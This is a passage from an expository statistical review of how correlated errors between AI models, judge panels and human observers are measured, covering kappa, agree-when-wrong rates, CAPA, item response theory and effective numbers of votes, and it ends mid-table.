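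The calculation uses guessed values for kappa and both accuracies, so it is worth repeating with less favourable ones. If the images turn out easier than planned, the interval will be wider than the one in the table.

### Intervals in the studies of 2026

Several studies published in 2026 use error consistency, and most of them show error bars. The bars mean quite different things in different studies, because each study's bars cover only the source of variation that its researchers examined.

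*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) follows the 2025 method, which Klein also worked on. Blurring the model-vs-human images before showing them to a CLIP network raised its average kappa with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. The paper gives bootstrap intervals for these scores in an appendix but not in the main table. A filter trained to maximise kappa reached 0.38, but it was trained on the test images, and a bootstrap interval does not measure how much of such a score comes from overfitting.

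The same study shows that the highest average kappa any set of right and wrong answers could achieve on the benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its kappa has to approach zero. More accurate models can therefore fall in the ranking because they make fewer errors than people.

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, half of the set that Geirhos and colleagues used. They scored each model against the average accuracy of the ten observers on each image and calculated intervals from 2,000 resamples. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa, 0.589. Its interval included 0.489, the average for pairs of people, so they describe the result as parity with people. Kappas for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, but some of that range must be noise because there were so few images.

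Other error bars show variation between observers or training runs, not uncertainty from the choice of images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the model-vs-human data and shows one standard deviation across pairs of observers. That indicates how much the pairs differ, and it would not shrink to zero even with unlimited images. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), the shaded bands are standard errors across two training runs of each model. They are therefore estimated from only two values, and they leave out the variation that comes from which images the benchmark contains.

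Xu and colleagues grouped the conditions by how hard people found them and left out those in which people were only guessing. They found that under mild distortion, convolutional networks, the older type of image model, resembled people more than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion the order was reversed. An overall average of kappa can hide this reversal even when its interval is narrow.

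Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat uncertainty most thoroughly, in *HumanVQA*. They gave 960 questions about images to 20 vision-language models and to people under four viewing conditions. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after seeing it. For each model, the researchers looked for the condition in which people's errors most resembled the model's, using a ratio that is approximately one minus kappa. The error bars on the kappas show variation across prompt wordings, but Kang and colleagues also resampled the questions 1,000 times to see whether each model's best match would change.

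Only five of the 20 models had the same best match in at least 80% of the resamples. GPT-4.1's best match, for example, was people who read the question first and took their time, but this held in only 61% of the resamples. The contrast between two families of models was much clearer than the result for most individual models, and Kang and colleagues based their conclusions on the families.

They also resampled the participants, which few of these studies do. Each question had only four to nine human answers per condition, so the human results were uncertain too. When they kept the questions fixed and resampled the participants, only six of the 20 models clearly leaned towards either the briefest, least informed viewing condition or the longest, best informed one.

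## More than 350 language models: measuring every pair on shared benchmarks

Graded items are plentiful when both members of a pair are language models, because public leaderboards hold the answers of hundreds of models to the same thousands of exam questions. Kim and colleagues used two of these leaderboards to calculate the agree-when-wrong rate for every pair of models.

The larger set of answers comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Kim and colleagues narrowed its 500 most accurate models to 349, partly by taking at most five from any individual who had adapted other people's models. The second leaderboard, Stanford University's HELM, has fewer models but includes commercial ones such as GPT and Claude.

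| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Pairs of models | 60,726 | 2,485 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Average agree-when-wrong rate | 42.3% | 60% |
| Rate from random guessing among wrong options | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models nearly always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 3,100 of the HELM questions (about 22%), and their answers differed on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

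Random guessing is a weak baseline, because models often favour certain positions in the list of options. If two models spread their wrong answers over three options in the proportions 50:30:20, they match 38% of the time without sharing any misconception. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore uses a baseline that preserves how often each model picks each wrong option. Position preferences are unlikely to explain the Hugging Face result, though, because two models would need to put nearly two thirds of their wrong answers on the same letter to match 42% of the time on ten-option questions.

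The third dataset has no answer key. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand, subtracted their rating from each model's, and correlated these differences between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, since a human rating that is too low makes every model look too generous on the same résumé.

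### Company, architecture, size and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then used linear regression to relate each pair's similarity to the features of its two models. Accuracy and size are measured in standard deviations, so their coefficients show the effect of a one-standard-deviation change.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
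| Same base architecture | +0.076 | | |
| Difference in size | −0.022 | | |
| Accuracy of first model | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Accuracy of second model | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
| Share of variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

For the résumés, "accuracy" means a model's correlation with the human ratings, and the effect of sharing a company is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On Hugging Face, two models with the same company and architecture have an expected rate of about 0.54, versus 0.40 for an otherwise similar pair that shares neither. But these features leave two thirds of the variation between pairs unexplained, so they are a poor substitute for a pair's own outcomes.

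Choosing a checker from another company may also reduce joint errors less than it reduces error correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. The error correlation on false claims was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But both models in a pair accepted a false claim almost as often across families (8.9%) as within them (9.8%), and with a second type of classifier the rate was higher across families. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

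### Effects on judges and hiring

Shared wrong answers distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues treated the answers of a strong model, the judge, as the answer key and compared each model's resulting score with its true accuracy. The error in the score is

judged accuracy − true accuracy = (share of questions with the same wrong answer) − (share on which only the judge is wrong)

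Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%, so the judge alone is wrong on 5%. If the two give the same wrong answer on a third of their joint errors, that is also 5% of questions, so the two terms cancel and the weaker model's score is correct. At the HELM average match rate of 60%, the score is 4 points too high. At 97%, the rate for two closely related Llama models, it is nearly 10 points too high.

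In the real data, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong also marks the right answer as wrong.

The hiring experiments simulated firms that use language models to rank applicants. If each of 20 firms ranked applicants at random and interviewed its top quarter, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

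Kim and colleagues also simulated job offers and found that correlation did not harm everyone. When every firm used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to be hired, but those who were hired got jobs they preferred, since several firms tended to want the same people. Firms did best with the latest model from each company. These models were more correlated than a random selection, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

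### A measure that uses answer probabilities

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from error consistency, or kappa, which does not distinguish between different wrong answers and ignores how sure a model is of its answer. Their alternative, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the same form:

CAPA = (a − c) / (1 − c)

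Here a is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, but both have new definitions. A language model gives every option o of a multiple-choice question a probability, p₁(o) for the first model and p₂(o) for the second. The observed agreement is the average over questions of

Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

which is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. For the chance agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and k the number of options:

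c = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(k − 1))

The first term corrects for accuracy, and the second assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. With four options, the expected agreement is 81% for two models that are 90% accurate and 33% for two that are 50% accurate. CAPA is zero when two models agree exactly as often as expected.

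Probabilities matter most when a model is undecided. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ, although the models are almost identical. If the first model instead gives 99% and 1%, and the second still gives 51% and 49%, their top answers match, although only the first has a clear preference. Counting top answers scores these cases as 0 and 1, while the sum above gives 0.50 and 0.51.

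CAPA also depends on the models' confidence, which is a drawback. If a model gives the right option 70% and each of three wrong options 10% on every question, comparing it with an exact copy of itself gives a = c = 0.52, so CAPA is zero. CAPA can therefore rise just because models become more certain. It can also be calculated without the models' probabilities, by giving the chosen option a probability of 1. In that form, it reduces to kappa when there are only two options.

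The two measures can rank pairs in opposite orders. Here three invented models answer ten four-option questions, and the right answer is always A:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | B | C | D | B | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Model Q | A | A | A | B | C | D | B | A | A | A |
| Model R | B | C | D | C | A | A | A | A | A | A |

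Each model gets four questions wrong, so c = 0.6² + 0.4²/3 = 0.413 for every pair.

| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agree-when-wrong rate | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| P and R | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

P is more like Q by the agree-when-wrong rate, but far more like R by CAPA. The agree-when-wrong rate ignores how often the models are wrong together, which matters a great deal when choosing a checker for P. Q would expose three of P's four errors by disagreeing, while R would expose only one.

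### Do better models err more alike?

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher averages on both benchmarks. This trend also appeared when they counted only top answers, so greater confidence cannot fully explain it. The trend was steeper among models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow users' requests. CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned ones.

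Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their regressions. But the kinds of questions models miss change as they improve. Better models no longer miss the easy questions on which wrong answers vary, so a larger share of their remaining errors is on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. When the key is wrong, good models can be marked wrong together for giving the correct answer. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, these can account for at most 6% of the errors of a model marked wrong on half the questions, but up to 30% for a model marked wrong on a tenth of them.

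A hypothetical benchmark shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 10% of its four-option questions are traps, on which every model chooses the same wrong option. On the other questions, models make errors independently and pick among the wrong options at random. Two weaker models each get half of these other questions wrong, and two stronger models each get a tenth wrong.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
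|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 55% | 19% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 10.9% |
| Same wrong answer | 17.5% | 10.3% |
| Agree-when-wrong rate | 54% | 94% |
| CAPA (top answers only) | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Phi | 0.09 | 0.47 |

All three similarity measures rise steeply, even though the stronger models behave no more alike on either kind of question and give the same wrong answer less often overall. Correcting for average accuracy does not fix this, because the correction treats all questions as equally hard.

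In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The regressions by Kim and colleagues also give a less uniform picture than their main conclusion. In an appendix, they repeat the analysis with a second measure: the share of questions with the same wrong answer among those that at least one model gets wrong. The coefficients give these predictions for models from different companies, where "strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below average accuracy:

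| Pair | Hugging Face, both wrong | Hugging Face, either wrong | HELM, both wrong | HELM, either wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Two weak models | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

With the second measure, two strong models on Hugging Face are no more alike than two weak ones, and only pairs of one strong and one weak model differ. The trend persists on HELM. The flat result on Hugging Face is still consistent with growing dependence between models' errors, because this measure would fall as models improved if their errors were independent.

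Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain their trend with capability. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that average CAPA was about the same in each group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder. However, each average combines strong and weak models, so the comparison does not show whether the trend holds among equally hard questions.

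### Adjusting for difficulty

The most direct reply to both papers is by Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg was also one of the authors of the study by Kim and colleagues, which had named differences in difficulty as a limitation. The reply analyses the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the probability that model j is right on item i as

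Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ sets how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as an item, so that the analysis could take account of tempting wrong options. They subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual outcomes and correlated what was left, which gives a residual correlation for each pair.

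When the analysis treated all items as equally difficult, most pairs had clearly positive correlations. When difficulty could vary between items, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Shared difficulty could therefore explain much of the apparent similarity between models.

But the adjustment can remove real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the residual correlations were little more than noise, because the method attributed any mistake these models shared to the difficulty of the question. The correlations among OpenAI's models reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of items and abilities can account for any pattern of joint errors. The data alone cannot determine how much to adjust, so they recommend choosing the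 adjustment on theoretical grounds and reporting results under several adjustments.

On HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were nearly independent after adjustment or too similar for the method to detect their dependence. On Hugging Face, however, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects, which the researchers take as evidence of real dependence. These analyses concern the amount of correlation and do not show whether the residual correlation grows with capability.

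Faulty answer keys need a separate check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses models' answers to flag suspect items, and reports that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) mentions MMLU-Redux, a cleaner set of questions for which 14 experts re-annotated part of the exam that HELM uses. Recalculating the trend on questions like these would show how much of it comes from mistakes in the key.

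*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tests language models as agents in financial markets instead of on exams, so it does not need an answer key. It finds that models with higher general capability behave more alike. This supports convergence in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that their errors converge, since capable agents may also agree because they recognise the same good decisions.

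### Why 60,726 pairs are not 60,726 observations

The regressions by Kim and colleagues treat each pair of models as a separate sample, but the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs. An unusual answer pattern in one model, such as a strong preference for one answer letter, therefore affects 348 observations.

A simple model of the rates shows the consequence. Let the rate for models i and j be

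yᵢⱼ = m + uᵢ + uⱼ + rᵢⱼ

where m is the overall average, u is each model's general tendency to agree with others, and r is specific to the pair. If these effects are independent with variances σᵤ² and σᵣ², the average over all pairs of n models has variance

4σᵤ²/n + 2σᵣ²/[n(n − 1)]

The first term shrinks only as the number of models grows, however many pairs they form. If the models' general tendencies account for half of the variance between pairs, then with 349 models the standard error of the average is about 13 times what the formula for independent observations gives, so the 60,726 pairs provide about as much information as 348 independent ones. Even 348 is an overestimate, because many of the models are adapted from the same base models.

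The standard errors of the accuracy coefficients have the same problem, since a model's accuracy is identical in all 348 of its pairs. The HELM coefficients are about 42 times their published standard errors, so they would still be clearly different from zero if those errors were ten times larger. Some smaller effects on Hugging Face would not, such as the effect of a model's own parameter count, which is only 2.6 to 3 standard errors from zero. Adding questions would make each pair's rate more precise but would not solve this problem, which comes from the number of models.

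One remedy is a permutation test that shuffles models instead of pairs. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) uses one to test whether more capable models have more similar internal representations, across 91 pairs from 14 models. The test keeps the similarities fixed and shuffles the capability scores among the models, so pairs that share a model stay linked. One measure of similarity had a rank correlation of 0.40 with capability. Treating the 91 pairs as independent would give a p-value below 0.0001, but the permutation test gave 0.033. The correlation also depended on the measure of similarity and was 0.68 for a second measure and −0.38 for a third.

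Leaving out one model at a time also checks whether a result depends on a single model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond their differences in overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without that model, only a smaller excess remained.

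## Nine language-model judges: from pairwise correlation to effective votes

To make grading more reliable, developers often ask several language models to judge the same item and take the majority answer. A formula from survey statistics converts the panel's average pairwise phi into an effective number of votes. This is the number of independent votes whose average would be as precise as the average of the panel's correlated votes.

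### The variance of an average

Suppose that k judges are each wrong on a share e of the items, and write 1 for a wrong judgement and 0 for a right one. Across items, each judge's outcomes have variance v = e(1 − e), and the outcomes of any two judges have covariance φv. The average of the k outcomes on an item is the share of judges that are wrong about it. Its variance combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

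variance of the average = [kv + k(k − 1)φv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

The average of m independent votes would have variance v/m. The two are equal when

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The panel counts as k independent votes when φ = 0 and as one vote when φ = 1. As the number of judges grows, m approaches 1/φ, so at φ = 0.25 a panel of any size counts as no more than four independent judges. If φ differs from pair to pair, the formula uses the mean over all pairs and is still exact as long as the judges have equal error rates.

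### Nine judges from seven companies

Guneet Kohli of Apple applied this formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled every item, and the most common human label counted as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets, split equally among the thirds with low, medium and high human disagreement.

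On the main dataset, MNLI, each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. The mean phi over the 36 pairs was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

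Pairwise correlations ranged from 0.161 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout) to 0.603 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The two same-company pairs had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average for the other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

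The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, 4.5 percentage points better than the average judge but practically the same as the best one (71.8%). On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Picking the best judge requires graded items, so a developer without them can't replace the panel with that judge. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, which also requires graded items, raised the majority's score on MNLI only to 72.2%.

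### What the interval covers

The paper gives a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31 for the 2.18 effective votes. Kohli calculated it by resampling the 1,000 items 10,000 times with the nine judges fixed, so it shows how much the result depends on which MNLI items were sampled. Kohli states that the interval does not extend to other datasets or panels.

The same nine judges show how much the task and the prompt matter:

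| Task | Mean φ | Effective votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.07–2.31 |
| MNLI, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.456 | 1.94 | 1.85–2.04 |
| SNLI (same question, other sentences) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 2.21–2.51 |
| AlphaNLI (which of two explanations fits) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 2.32–2.69 |
| RewardBench (which of two answers is better) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 1.83–2.20 |

Asking the judges to reason first moved the estimate outside the original interval, even though the items and judges were the same. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the judges' sampling more random hardly changed it.

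A rough calculation shows how much the estimate could vary with a different choice of judges. The 36 phis have a standard deviation of 0.111. If half of their variance comes from differences in how much each judge tends to share errors with the others, the formula for averages over pairs in the section on 350 models gives the mean phi a standard error of about 0.04. The corresponding interval runs from 1.9 to 2.6 effective votes, almost three times as wide as the published one. This calculation still treats the nine judges as a random sample of models, although Kohli chose them from among well-known systems.

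### Is there a limit of 2.6 votes?

Since 1/0.391 is about 2.6, Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed 2.6 effective votes. That follows only if every additional judge is as correlated with the rest as the first nine are with one another. The limit also changes with the task, and the same calculation gives 2.3 for these judges on RewardBench and 3.0 on AlphaNLI.

Kohli's subsets show that composition matters as much as size. The best set of five judges had 2.17 effective votes, about the same as all nine, and the best set of seven had 2.22. Adding the other two judges to those seven made the panel slightly less independent.

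Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested the limit directly with 32 judges on the same three ChaosNLI tasks. The panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, fewer than Kohli's nine judges had on each task. The formula implies mean phis of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, so the judges in the larger panel were also more correlated. A different panel of 32 judges had 1.68 effective votes on online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

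The limit therefore held in a panel more than three times as large, but it was observed for these models and tasks, and a lower mean phi would raise it. One industrial panel came close to passing 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), language models checked whether product descriptions on a shopping site supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges, and their mean phi of 0.36 gives 2.6 effective votes and a limit of 2.8.

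The mean correlation was 0.53 for the same model under two different prompts and 0.34 for two different models, so a new model adds more effective votes than a new prompt. If further models were also correlated at 0.34, fifteen models with one prompt each would give more than 2.6 effective votes.

Some studies put other correlations into the formula, so their results are not directly comparable. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the correlations between 13 judges' scores. These averaged 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which gives limits of 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes. Scores can also correlate because the judges are accurate, so these correlations do not necessarily mean that the judges make the same errors. A language model produced the reference labels for the dataset with the highest correlation.

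*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) uses correlations between votes predicting which version of a web page or product would win an A/B test. Sixteen votes carried as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Accuracy explains little of the correlation here, because the judges agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes.

### Averages and majorities

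The formula compares variances, and a majority vote depends on something else: how often more than half of the judges are wrong. Two panels can have the same error rates, the same phi for every pair and the same effective number of votes, yet very different majorities. Here are two invented panels of three judges:

| Items out of 1,000 | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| No judge wrong | 420 | 560 |
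| Exactly one wrong | 420 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 420 |
| All three wrong | 160 | 20 |
| **Majority wrong** | **160** | **440** |

In both panels, each judge is wrong on 300 items and each pair is wrong together on 160. Phi is therefore 0.33 for every pair, and both panels have 1.8 effective votes. But panel A's majority is wrong on 16% of the items and panel B's on 44%. A majority of three independent judges with the same individual error rate would be wrong on 21.6%, so panel A's majority is more accurate than that even though its judges' errors are positively correlated. Panel B's majority is less accurate than any one of its judges.

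Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, points out that pairwise correlations do not determine how often the majority is wrong. For three judges with equal pairwise joint error rates j, the majority is wrong at the rate 3j − 2t, where t is the share of items on which all three are wrong. Pairwise phis determine j but not t. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) traces the same point through decades of jury theory, including a method for calculating the highest and lowest majority accuracy possible for a given set of correlations.

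To get a single answer, Zhang assumes that each item has its own probability that a judge will get it right, that these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that the judges are independent once that probability is fixed. The correlation is then 1/(a + b + 1), and together with the error rate it determines how often the majority is wrong. For both panels above, this gives a majority error rate of 27.2%, far from the rate in either. The beta model is a reasonable default when only pairwise figures are available, but it cannot replace counting the majority's errors.

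Zhang's own data are an extreme case in which the problem hardly arises. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily calls to buy or sell 24 large stocks. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying at least 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models amounted to only 1.03 effective votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same accuracy would be right 64.9% of the time. Models that nearly always recommend buying will be right and wrong together whatever their reasons, because the same share price decides the result for all of them.

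Panels with similar numbers of effective votes can gain different amounts from majority voting. Kohli's panel had 2.2 effective votes, and its majority vote was almost no more accurate than its best judge. The 21 product judges of Scarinci and colleagues had 2.6, and their majority vote reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for the best judge.

Part of that lead comes from the way Scarinci and colleagues graded the items. The program that generated the product descriptions had given each item a label, and an expert reviewed only the 11% of items on which the majority contradicted that label. They automatically counted the majority as right on the other 89%. An audit of 400 of those items gave an estimated error rate of 2.4% among them, which would put the majority's accuracy closer to 93%. The best single judge's score would also change, so the size of the real advantage is uncertain.

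The effective number also depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate. If people split 60:30:10 over three labels, an error count treats the second and third labels as equally wrong, although the second is three times as popular. Li, Yu and Li compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. The 32 judges matched the human shares about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen human labels per item on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A third measure, which captures how varied the judges' deviations from the human shares are, gave an effective number of 4.2 to 6.5.

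They also looked for better panels of five and seven judges. They started with the most accurate individual models and, by replacing at most two, could always raise the majority's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the variety measure, by 25% to 56%. The replacements were weaker models that made different mistakes. But they chose and scored these panels on the same items, so some of the improvement would probably disappear on new items.

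### Panels that average numbers

The formula applies more directly when models give numerical answers that are then averaged. For the Fermi questions in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, described in the first section, thirty answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906 and were equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. At 0.591, the correlation between different models, thirty answers would be equivalent to 1.65 independent answers.

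Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team consisting only of the best model. Three rounds of debate made the answers within a team 93% less spread out but did not change the error they shared on each question.

The effective number also leaves out bias, a nonzero average error. In the main experiment all fifteen models overestimated on average, so combining them left the bias as large as a typical model's. If the biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced the combined bias almost fourfold.

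Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, did a similar analysis of forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.822, 0.748 and 0.742. Their mean of 0.771 gives about 1.2 effective forecasts, so averaging the three forecasts would reduce error variance by only about 15%. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made no difference.

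Spiro interprets the correlation as evidence that the three models share the same failures and behave like a single oracle with some noise. The correlation alone cannot show this, because every model's error includes the same outcome. For example, suppose two forecasters answer 50% plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions that resolve to yes half the time. Their errors correlate at 0.86, although they share no misconception. The low effective number still correctly describes how little averaging would help, since averaging cannot remove the uncertainty of the events themselves.

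### How much of the correlation is shared difficulty?

When some items are harder than others, judges' errors coincide even if the judges have no influence on one another, as Eckhardt and Lee proved for software. Kohli tried to measure how much of the coincidence comes from difficulty, using disagreement among people as the gauge of difficulty. Kohli sorted the MNLI items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, and estimated how often each judge gives each label in each group. Nine simulated judges then voted independently at those rates. Their majority was right on 94.0% of the items, 22 percentage points more than the real judges' majority.

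Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty, or 13.5% when items are divided into ten difficulty groups instead of three. A second test also suggests that difficulty has a small effect. Shuffling each judge's errors among items in the same group, which keeps the effect of difficulty as measured by the groups and removes everything else, reduced the mean phi from 0.391 to 0.060.

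Kohli's simulated human panel supports a similar figure. Drawing ten labels at random from the 100 for each MNLI item gave 5.8 effective votes, which corresponds to a phi of about 0.08. The draws for any given item are independent, so all of this correlation comes from people disagreeing more on some items than on others.

These tests can only detect difficulty that people share. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the judges still had 2.67 effective votes, which implies a phi of about 0.30. The judges may have learned the same misconceptions, or those items may be hard for language models but not for people.

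The 51 items on which every judge was wrong are similarly ambiguous. Thirty-six came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. But in about half of the 51, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none, which looks like a shared bias.

In the working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) measured difficulty from the models' own answers and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across 395 models and 27,842 items, the median agreement between models was 0.498 on the CAPA scale of Goel and colleagues. After Zinner fitted an item-response model of the kind described in the previous section, the median residual correlation was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the overlap was consistent with shared difficulty.

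The two medians are on different scales, so the drop from one to the other does not measure how much is explained by item difficulty. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs, about 4%, had enough items in common to qualify. A more basic problem is that a fit of this kind sets each item's difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers roughly equals the actual number, which makes the models' residuals on any item add up to about zero. If all k models have answered all the items and their residuals vary by similar amounts, the average residual correlation has to be close to −1/(k − 1). For hundreds of models that is practically zero, even if the models share many misconceptions.

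Zinner says that the residual correlation is not proof of independence. In a further test, ten models answered 1,500 new items, and a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) remained between families after the adjustment. If adjusting for difficulty removed some shared mistakes in this test too, the true dependence is larger.

The study by Jo, Garg and Raghavan comes closest to a scholarly repetition of this comparison. They found that adjusting for difficulty shrank the correlations between language models but could also hide the similarity of OpenAI's models. They found the same effect when they controlled how the models were built. For that test, they trained 57 simple classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, 40 of which were random forests, which combine many decision trees.

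The correlations among the forests disappeared when the analysis included only forests, and emerged as the researchers added other types of classifier. They were clearest after the researchers added 25 artificial models whose errors were unrelated to the case. By contrast, allowing the models several kinds of ability instead of one pushed the residual correlations between language models towards zero.

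This repeats Zinner's result and explains why that result is weak evidence of independence, but it does not establish how much of Kohli's 0.391 is due to difficulty. Estimating difficulty from human disagreement probably understates that share, because it misses whatever is hard only for models. Fitting difficulty to the models' own answers overstates it whenever the models share avoidable mistakes. The error rates of models outside the panel could be a compromise, though those models may have learned from much of the same text.

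The cause of the correlation matters mainly when the panel judges items with a different mix of difficulty. On similar items, the effective number of votes depends only on the unadjusted phi.

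## Sixty-seven language models: what pairwise correlation cannot show

The share of items on which every model in a group is wrong is the group's all-wrong rate. Pairwise data do not determine it, just as they do not determine how often a panel's majority is wrong. Take three models, A, B and C, that are each wrong on half of the items. In one version of the group the number of errors on an item is always even, and in the other it is always odd:

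| Models that are wrong | Always even | Always odd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| Only A | 0% | 25% |
| Only B | 0% | 25% |
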